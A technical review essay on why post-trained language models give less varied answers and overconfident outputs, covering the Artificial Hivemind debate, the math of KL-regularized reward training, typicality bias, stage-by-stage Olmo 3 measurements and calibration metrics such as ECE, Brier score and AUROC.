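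They also argue, more damagingly, that time is a convenient example. They asked for metaphors for eleven other topics, chosen in advance, and had Claude Fable 5 sort 100 answers per topic by main idea, twice. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and 72% of those about change, but only 23% of those about nature. The effective number of ideas was 1.6 for time and 4.9 for nature. Someone who saw only the plot for time would greatly overestimate how similar the answers are on most other topics.

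### How similar are two different ideas?

Jiang and colleagues used random pairs of answers from their whole collection as a baseline, and these had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Such a pair might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph on what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Schaeffer and colleagues measured a median similarity of 0.11 for pairs of answers to different prompts, and only about one pair in 2,000 exceeded 0.8. Answers to the same prompt will exceed this baseline just by staying on topic, whether or not they are original.

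They propose a stricter comparison, between two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. They built this comparison from the shared data in two ways. Claude Fable 5 sorted 100 answers to each of 15 prompts by core idea, and a clustering procedure grouped the answers to 50 prompts.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
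|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (Claude Fable 5) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different clusters (algorithm) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, same model (original study) | – | 81% | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. A randomly chosen pair that shares an idea has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen pair that does not about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. No single threshold suits every prompt, because the typical similarity of different ideas under the clustering procedure ranged from 0.26 on one prompt to 0.90 on another.

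Part of the original effect remains under the stricter baseline. The original study's pairs exceed a similarity of 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas (61% against 32% or 20%). This ratio is rough, partly because the 61% comes from a run with min-p, an alternative way of choosing tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the figures for the standard settings are at least as high. Jiang and colleagues also describe the 61% as a share of response pairs, but judging by its caption, the chart behind it shows the share of queries by the average similarity of their responses. If so, the ratio compares averages with single pairs.

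It also compares answers from one model with answers from a pool of 43. The averages between models, which range from 0.71 to 0.82, are a better test of whether different models resemble each other. Two different ideas typically score around the lower end of that range, so some pairs of models may be no more alike than answering the same prompt makes them. The evidence for repetition within a model is stronger than the evidence for a hivemind across models, although Jiang and colleagues emphasize the latter more.

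A healthy population would exceed the stricter, different-ideas baseline, because people also share ideas. Suppose that 60% of same-idea pairs and 20% of different-idea pairs exceed 0.8. A crowd that divides evenly among four ideas then has 30% of its pairs above the threshold (0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%). If 70% of the crowd choose one idea and the rest divide evenly among the other three, the share is 41%. Exceeding the baseline is therefore not in itself a sign of collapse. The baseline may also be higher than it would be for people, because models wrote all the answers behind it, and a common style could make their different ideas look more alike. Schaeffer and colleagues found that style alone adds almost nothing to similarity when the topics differ, but they could not determine whether it does when the topic is the same.

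One of the original measurements had no baseline. For each query, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models, took the 50 that were most similar to each other, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8, where completely separate models would give 1. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the number expected from indistinguishable models by treating the 50 answers as a random draw. Such a draw misses any given model with a probability of about 12.5%, so it would include 25 × 0.875, or about 22, models on average. The measured 8 is closer to 1 than to 22. But the most similar answers are not a random draw, and nobody knows what number 25 human writers would produce.

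The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the basic measurement. They found an average similarity within a model of 0.805, so their mostly newer models are no more varied by this standard. They dispute the two clusters, the meaning of the 0.8 threshold and the conclusion that only changes to training can help, but they do not claim that models are diverse, and they leave open whether the Artificial Hivemind is real. Jiang and colleagues concede in their paper's limitations that the contrast between river and weaver may be too simple and that embedding similarity may miss some of the variety in creative answers. They still consider the evidence for a hivemind effect across models clear.

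### What a sound baseline needs

Neither study includes people's answers to the same prompts, which are the obvious baseline for a model's answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. If a model asked for a metaphor does so 80% of the time, it is imitating people if 80% of them would do the same, but it has collapsed if only 20% would. Identical answers need the same baseline, because people who complete the phrase "as busy as a" will also often give the same word.

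Collecting such answers has become difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues paid participants to respond to three prompts, but dropped the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. A credible collection would need a way to verify that a person wrote each answer.

The answers should also match in length and form. In the metaphor data, including answers that list several metaphors raises the effective number from 1.86 to 6.2. If models wrote lists while people wrote one sentence each, the models could look more creative only because they wrote more. Sample size also matters, since the same clustering method found 42 clusters in 2,150 answers and at most 18 in 750.

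It is less clear which people to compare a model with. Fifty answers from a model could be compared with one answer each from fifty people, or with fifty answers from one person who forgets each answer before giving the next. The fifty people's answers will usually be more varied. They are the right comparison if the worry is that millions of users who used to write their own mottos now get them from one model. To test the claim that a model is less creative than an individual writer, the right comparison is the one forgetful person, but nobody can run that experiment properly.

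Finally, the similarity measure needs checking against human judgement. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend asking people which answers they find similar, then choosing the measure and threshold that fit best. NoveltyBench partly did this by training its classifier on human labels. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, that classifier ranks a pair of answers that people consider equivalent above a pair that they do not about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

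### Comparisons with people and known distributions

Several studies measure how AI assistance changes human writing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarises some of them. Doshi and Hauser found that AI assistance improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Padmakumar and He found less varied content in essays that people wrote with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Anderson and colleagues found that ChatGPT users had more ideas, and more detailed ones, than users of another creativity tool, but that the ideas differed less from user to user. These results bear directly on the fear that human expression will become more uniform, but they don't measure how a model's own answers compare with people's.

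Opinion surveys are better suited to that because they record how many people chose each answer. Skobelev and colleagues use the collision probability $C$, the chance that two independent answers are the same, and divide the model's value by the human one:

$$C(p) = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad R = \frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

Here $p$ is the human distribution and $q$ the model's. ($1/C$ is the Hill number of order 2.) A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's. A higher ratio means they are too uniform, and a lower one means they are too varied, which is called over-dispersion. For a question that 80% of people answer with yes, $C(p)$ is 0.68. A model that answers yes 99% of the time has a collision probability of 0.98 and a ratio of 1.44, while one that answers yes half the time has a collision probability of 0.50 and a ratio of 0.74.

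Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, on two American surveys and the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. They call these base models, but the models had already gone through post-training. Each prompt described a demographic group and gave a survey question with its possible answers. The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to those answers with the answers of at least 60 real people from that group.

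Three of the four models were clearly too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning that their effective number of answers was between one third and two thirds of the human number. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started with a ratio close to 1. This is good evidence of collapse relative to people, with a proper human baseline. However, the models were small and chose from a list of options, so the result may not carry over to larger models or free text.

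In a second test, Skobelev and colleagues compared Python programs written by the models with programs that people had submitted to coding websites. Two programs very rarely match exactly, so they measured how similar the programs were in structure. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models were more uniform than the human programmers, and both Qwen models were more varied. So a post-trained model can be too varied as well as too uniform, and Qwen3.5-4B was too varied on code but too uniform on surveys.

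Some of that extra variety may come from mistakes. The human programs were all accepted solutions, whereas the model's programs only had to be valid Python. There are many more ways to get a program wrong than right, so a model could easily look more varied than the people by making more mistakes.

Further supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they had started above or below it. On the surveys, all four models had ratios within 10% of 1 after roughly 3,000 examples. Training on fewer examples could move a ratio away from 1. Qwen3.5-2B, which had started close to the human level, rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it came back down.

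A short calculation explains why imitation can go wrong in either direction. Suppose one trains the same model many times on different samples of human answers. Let $b$ be the difference between its average probabilities and the human ones, and $V$ the total variance of its probabilities from one training run to the next. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] = C(p) + V + \sum_i b_i^2 + 2\sum_i p_i b_i$$

$V$ and the squared differences can only make the model's answers more alike. For example, if half the runs on a fair coin end up at 40% heads and half at 60%, the average is right, but each run has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. The last term can be negative and outweigh the others, as when a model that has barely begun to learn still assigns 50% to an outcome whose true probability is 80%. In experiments with thousands of small models on artificial languages, Skobelev and colleagues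 found that models gave over-dispersed answers when they started from random values and had very little data. With more data, the same kind of model mostly gave answers that were too alike.

They also prove that the two collision probabilities cannot differ by more than the square root of the KL divergence (in natural logarithms):

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D(p \,\|\, q)}$$

A model whose probabilities are close enough to the human ones must therefore have about the right amount of variety, but a model can also have the right amount of variety with the wrong probabilities. If 70% of people answer yes to a yes/no question and the model does so 30% of the time, the collision probability is 0.58 for both and the ratio is 1, even though the model usually gives the minority answer. A comparison with human variety therefore also needs a check on which answers the model gives.

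For some tasks, the correct distribution is known. A fair die lands on each number one sixth of the time, so favouring one number is an error, however people would answer. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) reach the conclusion stated in the title. The randomness result fits janus's earlier observation that text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number on a die. Creativity has no known correct distribution, so any verdict on it depends on who judges the results and how.

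The Hivemind study also has no comparison with base models (those without instruction training), though Jiang and colleagues plan to add them. The similarity it found could therefore come from post-training, from pretraining on much the same text, or from developers training their models on each other's outputs.

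## Why does post-training narrow what a model says?

Post-training narrows a model's outputs for several reasons, and their effects can add up. The usual objective in reward training strongly favours the highest-scoring answer, human raters prefer familiar text, and the example answers used for fine-tuning often come from only a few other models. Researchers disagree about which of these matters most, and the most detailed comparison so far suggests that it depends on the training data.

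### The optimum of reward training

A model that chases reward alone may end up producing gibberish that happens to fool the reward model. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally a copy of the model from before this stage. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the reference model's probability for an answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the probability under the model in training, and $r(y)$ the reward. The objective is then

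$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and the KL divergence $D$ uses natural logarithms.

An exact formula exists for the distribution that maximises $J$. *DreOPD* (2026) proves it for flow-matching models, another kind of generative model, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states it for language models. The first step is to write the reward as $r(y) = \beta \ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and move it inside the logarithm of the KL divergence:

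$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The sum now looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, turns them into a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective gives

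$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Training cannot change the first term, because $Z$ depends only on the reference model and the rewards. The second term is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So this training can at best produce the reference distribution with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. DPO has the same target.

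### Small differences in reward

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used this formula to ask whether the target itself is diverse. They compared the probabilities of two answers, which removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} \cdot e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose two jokes are equally likely under the reference model, and the reward model scores one 0.6 and the other 0.5. With $\beta = 0.01$, the target distribution makes the first joke $e^{0.1/0.01} = e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the second, even though hardly anyone would notice the difference in quality.

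Now suppose the rewards are equal, but the reference model is four times as likely to produce one joke as the other. The exponential is then $e^0 = 1$, so the target keeps the same 4 to 1 ratio for any choice of $\beta$. The table shows both results for different strengths of the penalty.

| $\beta$ | Odds for a joke with 0.1 more reward, from an even start | Its share in the target if it starts at 20% | Share of a joke that starts at 20% and has equal reward |
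|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 22% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.98% | 20% |
| 0.001 | about $10^{43}$ to 1 | practically 100% | 20% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. (The number has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, since multiplying both the rewards and $\beta$ by ten leaves the target unchanged.)

Two answers end up equally likely when the one that is rarer under the reference model earns extra reward equal to $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. For a ratio of 4 to 1 and $\beta$ at 0.01, that is 0.014. Both jokes keep at least 10% of the probability only if the rarer one's reward advantage is between about −0.008 and 0.036. A reward model is unlikely to score two equally funny jokes that consistently, so its random errors are enough to make one of them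 dominate.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked the tie condition in a small simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. The formula predicted that the preferred answer would switch at a $\beta$ of about 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10 in the simulation.

This makes collapse a property of the objective. Even with perfect optimisation, unlimited data and an error-free reward, training would lead to $\pi^*$, so better training brings the model closer to a narrow distribution. Reversing the penalty to $D(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ changes the formula for the target but helps little. GX-Chen and colleagues show that equal rewards still leave the reference ratios unchanged and that a weak penalty still concentrates the target. They use the result about equal rewards to design a remedy.

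### When collapse does not follow

A strong penalty preserves more variety, including bad answers. It can't selectively preserve good alternatives, because the formula depends only on the reward and the reference probability.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. The probability does stay above zero, but it can be so small that the answer almost never appears. In the table, at a $\beta$ of 0.01, a user would have to ask for thousands of jokes to see the second joke.

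Equal rewards are a more serious exception. A program that checks maths answers typically gives every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0. Suppose the reference model gives one correct solution 40% of the time, another correct solution 10%, and wrong answers the remaining 50%. With a weak penalty, the target gives the two correct solutions 80% and 20%. The wrong answers are gone, but the correct solutions keep their original 4-to-1 ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues still count a very lopsided target as collapse, and it is collapse for a user who needs the rarer solution, but the imbalance comes from the reference model, not from the reward.

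The formula does not apply when there is no penalty ($\beta = 0$). Every distribution over correct answers then earns the same reward, whether it uses one solution or a hundred, so the objective neither requires nor prevents collapse. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that some developers set $\beta$ to zero in practice. The formula also does not cover supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward.

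### Training can go beyond its target

When all correct answers earn the same reward, models often lose more variety than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2. Each number earned a reward of 1 if it was formatted correctly, so the target had the same ratio of 1s to 2s as the original model. Yet across penalties from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the original model already preferred, so any run that settled on 2 had settled on the number that was less likely under the target.

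Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the narrowing to how training moves the model towards its target. Maximising $J$ is the same as minimising $D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which penalises a model heavily for giving answers that are nearly impossible under the target but only lightly for leaving out some of the target's good answers. The opposite divergence, $D(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, penalises omissions heavily. They therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover towards a single target, the base model with its wrong answers filtered out, using a range of divergences between these two.

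The training set contained about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. The runs that penalized omissions most solved the largest share of test problems when given 256 attempts at each. The best success rate on a single attempt came from runs among those that penalized omissions least. All the runs had the same target, so the difference must come from how closely the model matched that target and in what ways it still differed.

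GX-Chen and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete. They argue that a divergence favours a few modes only if the model cannot represent the whole target. A sufficiently flexible model can match the target exactly, which makes both divergences zero. This argument applies to a model that reaches the optimum, but real training stops earlier, and the Lean results suggest that the choice of divergence then matters a good deal.

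Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe another way to lose variety during training. They study an idealised model that has one adjustable score per answer and follows the steepest path to a higher average reward. The ratio between two answers then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

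where $a_i$, the advantage, is the answer's reward minus the current average reward. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the more common one has a larger $p$ and therefore gains faster. In the maths example, which starts with 40%, 10% and 50%, the ratio between the correct solutions would rise from 4 to 1 to about 10 to 1 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 10%, and to about 30 to 1 when it has fallen to 1% (treating the wrong answers as one).

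A KL penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum has a ratio of 4 to 1 again, so Sinha and colleagues go too far when they call the resulting collapse inevitable with or without a penalty. The drift also slows as the wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks towards zero. But a penalty of 0.001 is so weak that training may well end before the penalty has undone the drift, which would explain the runs that produced only 1s.

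### Raters like familiar text

The reward can also favour common answers directly. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that human raters prefer text that sounds familiar, even when it is no better than the alternative. They call this typicality bias and connect it to older findings in psychology, such as people's tendency to like things more after repeated exposure and to more readily believe statements that are easy to process.

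A base model's probability for a text is a convenient measure of how typical the text is. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward as true quality plus a term for typicality (leaving out noise):

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$$

A positive $\alpha$ means that raters favour typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\alpha \ln \pi_0(y)/\beta}$, which is $\pi_0(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$. The result is

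$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The bias raises the whole reference distribution to a power $\gamma$ greater than 1. Take three equally good answers with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let $\alpha$ be twice $\beta$, so that $\gamma$ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.160, gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 1.9, even though no answer is better than another.

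When two answers are equally good, the bias favors the more typical one, so a 4 to 1 preference in the reference model becomes 64 to 1. Without the bias, the ratio would stay at 4 to 1. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to one third, except that it applies to whole answers, while the temperature setting applies to one token at a time. Users therefore can't in general reverse it by raising the temperature.

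To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, then computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The answer with the higher average tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with an uncertainty of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

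How much collapse this bias causes is much harder to say, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the estimate of 0.57 is based on the average per token. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula with $\beta$ at 0.01 would give a $\gamma$ of 58, which would wipe out nearly all variety. But for answers of 100 tokens, the average is the total divided by 100, so the matching $\alpha$ is 0.0057 and $\gamma$ is only 1.57. The three answers would then have probabilities of 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $\gamma$ would be 1.06 and the effect would be barely noticeable.

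Some of the measured preference for typical text may also be a preference for quality. Two answers with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity, and clear prose is often easier to predict. If raters are rewarding good writing, part of the typicality term belongs in $r_{\text{true}}$.

If the bias is real, more data will not remove it, because, as Skobelev and colleagues note, even a perfectly estimated reward would reproduce the raters' taste. Replacing human raters with language models may not help either. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), Wataoka and colleagues found that models acting as judges prefer text they can easily predict, no matter who wrote it.

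Typicality bias can directly affect a model only when its training uses preferences. A program that checks proofs can't introduce it, and supervised fine-tuning doesn't use raters' comparisons. A fine-tuned model can still pick up the bias indirectly if its example answers come from another model trained on preferences, much as RLHF may have influenced text-davinci-002.

### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

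Most developers publish only the final model, so outsiders cannot see at which stage the variety disappeared. Olmo 3 is an exception, because its release includes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from every stage. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks with 16 answers per prompt. The checkpoints are the base model and three lines of models that descend from it:

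- **Think** has three checkpoints. Supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs of answers followed, and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.
- **Instruct** also has three checkpoints and goes through the same three stages. Its supervised stage starts from the fine-tuned Think model, not from the base model. It used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, and left out the written reasoning.
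- **RL-Zero** has six checkpoints. Each comes from reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, with rewards for maths, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

The next table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance and averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
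|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost 62% of the base model's variety in the first stage and almost nothing more after that. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the narrow source of its examples, two teacher models with similar habits that Think learned to copy. Variety fell most on tasks about contested values and common misconceptions, by 78% and 79% over the whole Think line.

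The figure of −38 for Instruct compares the fine-tuned Instruct model with the base model, but training began from the fine-tuned Think model, which had only 38% of the base model's variety left. Supervised fine-tuning on the Instruct examples raised that to 62%. This increase agrees with Skobelev and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety.

DPO then removed 23 of Instruct's remaining 62 points, or about 37%, but only 4 of Think's remaining 38, or about 11%. Think had fewer points left to remove, which may explain part of the difference but not all of it, because DPO also removed a smaller share of them. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a collapsed model barely distinguishes between the preferred and rejected answers in a pair, so DPO has little effect on it. The two lines also used different preference pairs, and GPT models had judged some of Instruct's.

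The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety, but this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because the models also improved much less. They answered between 50% and 61% of the school maths problems in GSM8K correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and a model that has hardly changed will keep most of its variety. The average also includes tasks the reward did not apply to, such as story writing, where RL-Zero's stories were about as varied as the base model's and no better. Where the reward did apply, the loss of variety could be large. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's, although some of the variety lost on a maths task is wrong answers.

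The type of reward made some difference too. The RL-Zero model trained to follow instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and the one trained on code kept 88%. None of the reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 used a KL penalty, so these results show that training without one need not cause a general collapse, at least over runs of this length. For the same reason, they do not test GX-Chen and colleagues' formula.

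Karouzos and colleagues conclude in their summary that the composition of the data determines the collapse. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, which they also make, that the stage at which variety disappears varies with the data. Instruct and Think differ simultaneously in their examples, starting points and preference pairs. A cleaner test would fine-tune the same base model twice on the same prompts, once with answers from two teachers and once with answers from twenty, and then apply identical DPO to both. The study also covers only one model family at one size. Even with different data, the two lines ended up close together, at 38% and 34%, so the data may affect when variety is lost more than how much is lost.

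### Which stage is to blame?

Earlier studies each tended to blame one stage. Robert Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF reduces variety compared with supervised fine-tuning. As Karouzos and colleagues summarise the later work, O'Mahony and colleagues blamed the reward stage for creative tasks, Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop at DPO in story writing, and Dang and colleagues blamed supervised fine-tuning for reasoning tasks. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserves variety and DPO destroys it. After alignment, between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, got answers that all had the same meaning. (For a factual question, that is sometimes what a user wants.)

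These findings conflict less than they appear to. A comparison between RLHF and supervised fine-tuning cannot detect diversity that fine-tuning had already removed from the base model. In Olmo's Instruct line, DPO would look like the main cause of the loss if a researcher started measuring after the supervised stage, but measuring from the base model would show that most of the loss came before DPO. In the Think line, measuring after the supervised stage would show hardly any loss. The RLHFlow models that Yang and colleagues measured resemble Think, since most of their drop in Branching Factor also came in the first stage of training.

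Preference training often narrows a model further, and typicality bias and the formula for the optimum both give reasons to expect this. But training on narrow examples can cause most of the loss of variety before preference training begins, so the evidence doesn't support "RLHF causes mode collapse" as a general rule.

Post-training data can also leave specific traces that could not be predicted from the training objective. For example, many models write stories about someone called Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

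The chat template, the fixed set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply, may also narrow what a model says. Yun and colleagues found that such templates reduce variety. Experiments by janus make this plausible, since text-davinci-002 gave random numbers that were spread much more evenly when the prompt looked like a Python session. Karouzos and colleagues tested Think without its written reasoning, and across the 15 tasks this brought back almost no variety, apart from a small increase in stories and in one test of following instructions. But they suppressed the reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section before the answer, so the model was still replying in its usual chat format and the test doesn't settle whether the template reduces variety.

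The template's effect also largely depends on the training stages. Its markers mean little to a base model that has rarely or never seen them. During post-training, they repeatedly appear before the same kind of answer, and the model learns to give that kind of answer whenever they appear. If so, prompts that look different may still recover some of the lost variety.

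## How is overconfidence measured, and where does it come from?

A model is overconfident when its confidence in its answers is higher than the share that are correct. Training that concentrates probability on one answer also makes the model appear more confident in that answer, whether or not it is correct. To check whether the added confidence is justified, we need to measure the model's confidence and compare it with its accuracy.

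### Three readings of confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer. Researchers can also ask the same question several times and count how many samples give the same answer. A third method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which researchers call verbalised confidence.

These readings can differ widely for the same answer. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. The model settles on 1932 halfway through its written reasoning, then answers "1932" with a stated confidence of 90%. The token probability of that final "1932" is 99%, because the reasoning above it already contains the year. But when the user asks ten times, only six runs end with 1932, so the confidence measured by agreement between runs is 60%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that written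 reasoning inflates token probabilities in this way.

Agreement is easy to count for years but harder for sentences. If the ten answers are all worded differently, a naive count finds ten different answers and an entropy of 3.32 bits. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, first groups the samples by meaning and then computes the entropy of the groups. An entailment classifier can do the grouping by putting two answers together if each implies the other. With groups of six, three and one, the semantic entropy is

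$$0.6 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.6} + 0.3 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.3} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.1} \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}$$

which is an effective number of about 2.5 answers. A low semantic entropy means that the model keeps giving answers with the same meaning.

A stated percentage is the easiest measure of confidence to obtain, and it works with any chatbot. But the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, and ordinary training doesn't force it to match either of the other two measures.

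### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Take a model that has answered ten questions and given a confidence for each:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 85% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.15 |
| 65% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.15 |
| 55% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.45 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

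$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

With ten equal-width bins, each row of the table has its own bin, and the ECE is (4 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.45) / 10 = 0.23. With five bins, the 95% and 85% answers fall in the same bin. Their average confidence is 92% and their accuracy is 83%, so the underconfidence in the second row cancels part of the overconfidence in the first, and the ECE falls to 0.17. With two bins, all ten answers fall in the upper bin, where the average confidence is 79% and the accuracy is 80%. The ECE is then 0.01, which makes the model look almost perfectly calibrated.

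Narrow bins, by contrast, can show gaps between confidence and accuracy even when a model is perfectly calibrated, because each bin holds few answers. A bin with two answers, for example, can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. An ECE therefore means little without the number of bins and the number of answers.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $q_i$ and the outcome $a_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

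$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (q_i - a_i)^2$$

For the table this comes to 0.19. The single wrong answer at 95% contributes almost half of it.

Now compare a model that also gets eight of the ten questions right but gives 80% every time. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.16, both better than before. Yet its confidence cannot help anyone decide which two answers to distrust. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures exactly that. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model that always gives 80% scores 0.5. The model in the table scores 0.44, so its confidence is slightly worse than useless for picking out mistakes. AUROC in turn ignores calibration altogether: halving every confidence leaves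 it unchanged. (The Brier score responds to both properties, and it splits mathematically into a calibration part and a part for how informative the confidence is.)

In real models, the choice of reading can make a large difference. Damani and colleagues tested one 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, while the average token probability for the same answers had an ECE of 0.36 and an AUROC of 0.72. The two readings were about equally overconfident, but only the token probabilities helped tell right answers from wrong ones.

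Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report an even wider gap between stated confidence and token entropy. In four families of open models, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, so the models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. The entropy of the token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.757 on the pooled data. Their questions included many traps, such as medical syndromes that do not exist, and the models were most confident about the most plausible of these. On ordinary question sets, stated confidence usually does a little better than chance, so the reversal may not apply outside such traps. Token entropy was also misleading for citations, because it was lower when models invented them than when they gave real ones.

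### Entropy calibration

A percentage makes sense for a question with one right answer. A story or an encyclopedia article has no single right continuation, but there is a related test for it. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study whether a model's entropy over its own outputs equals its log loss on real text, a definition that goes back to Mark Braverman and colleagues in 2020. With $p$ for the distribution of real text and $q$ for the model's, the condition is

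$$-\sum_y q(y) \log q(y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log q(y)$$

The left side is the average surprisal the model would have if its own distribution were true, and the right side is its average surprisal on text that people wrote.

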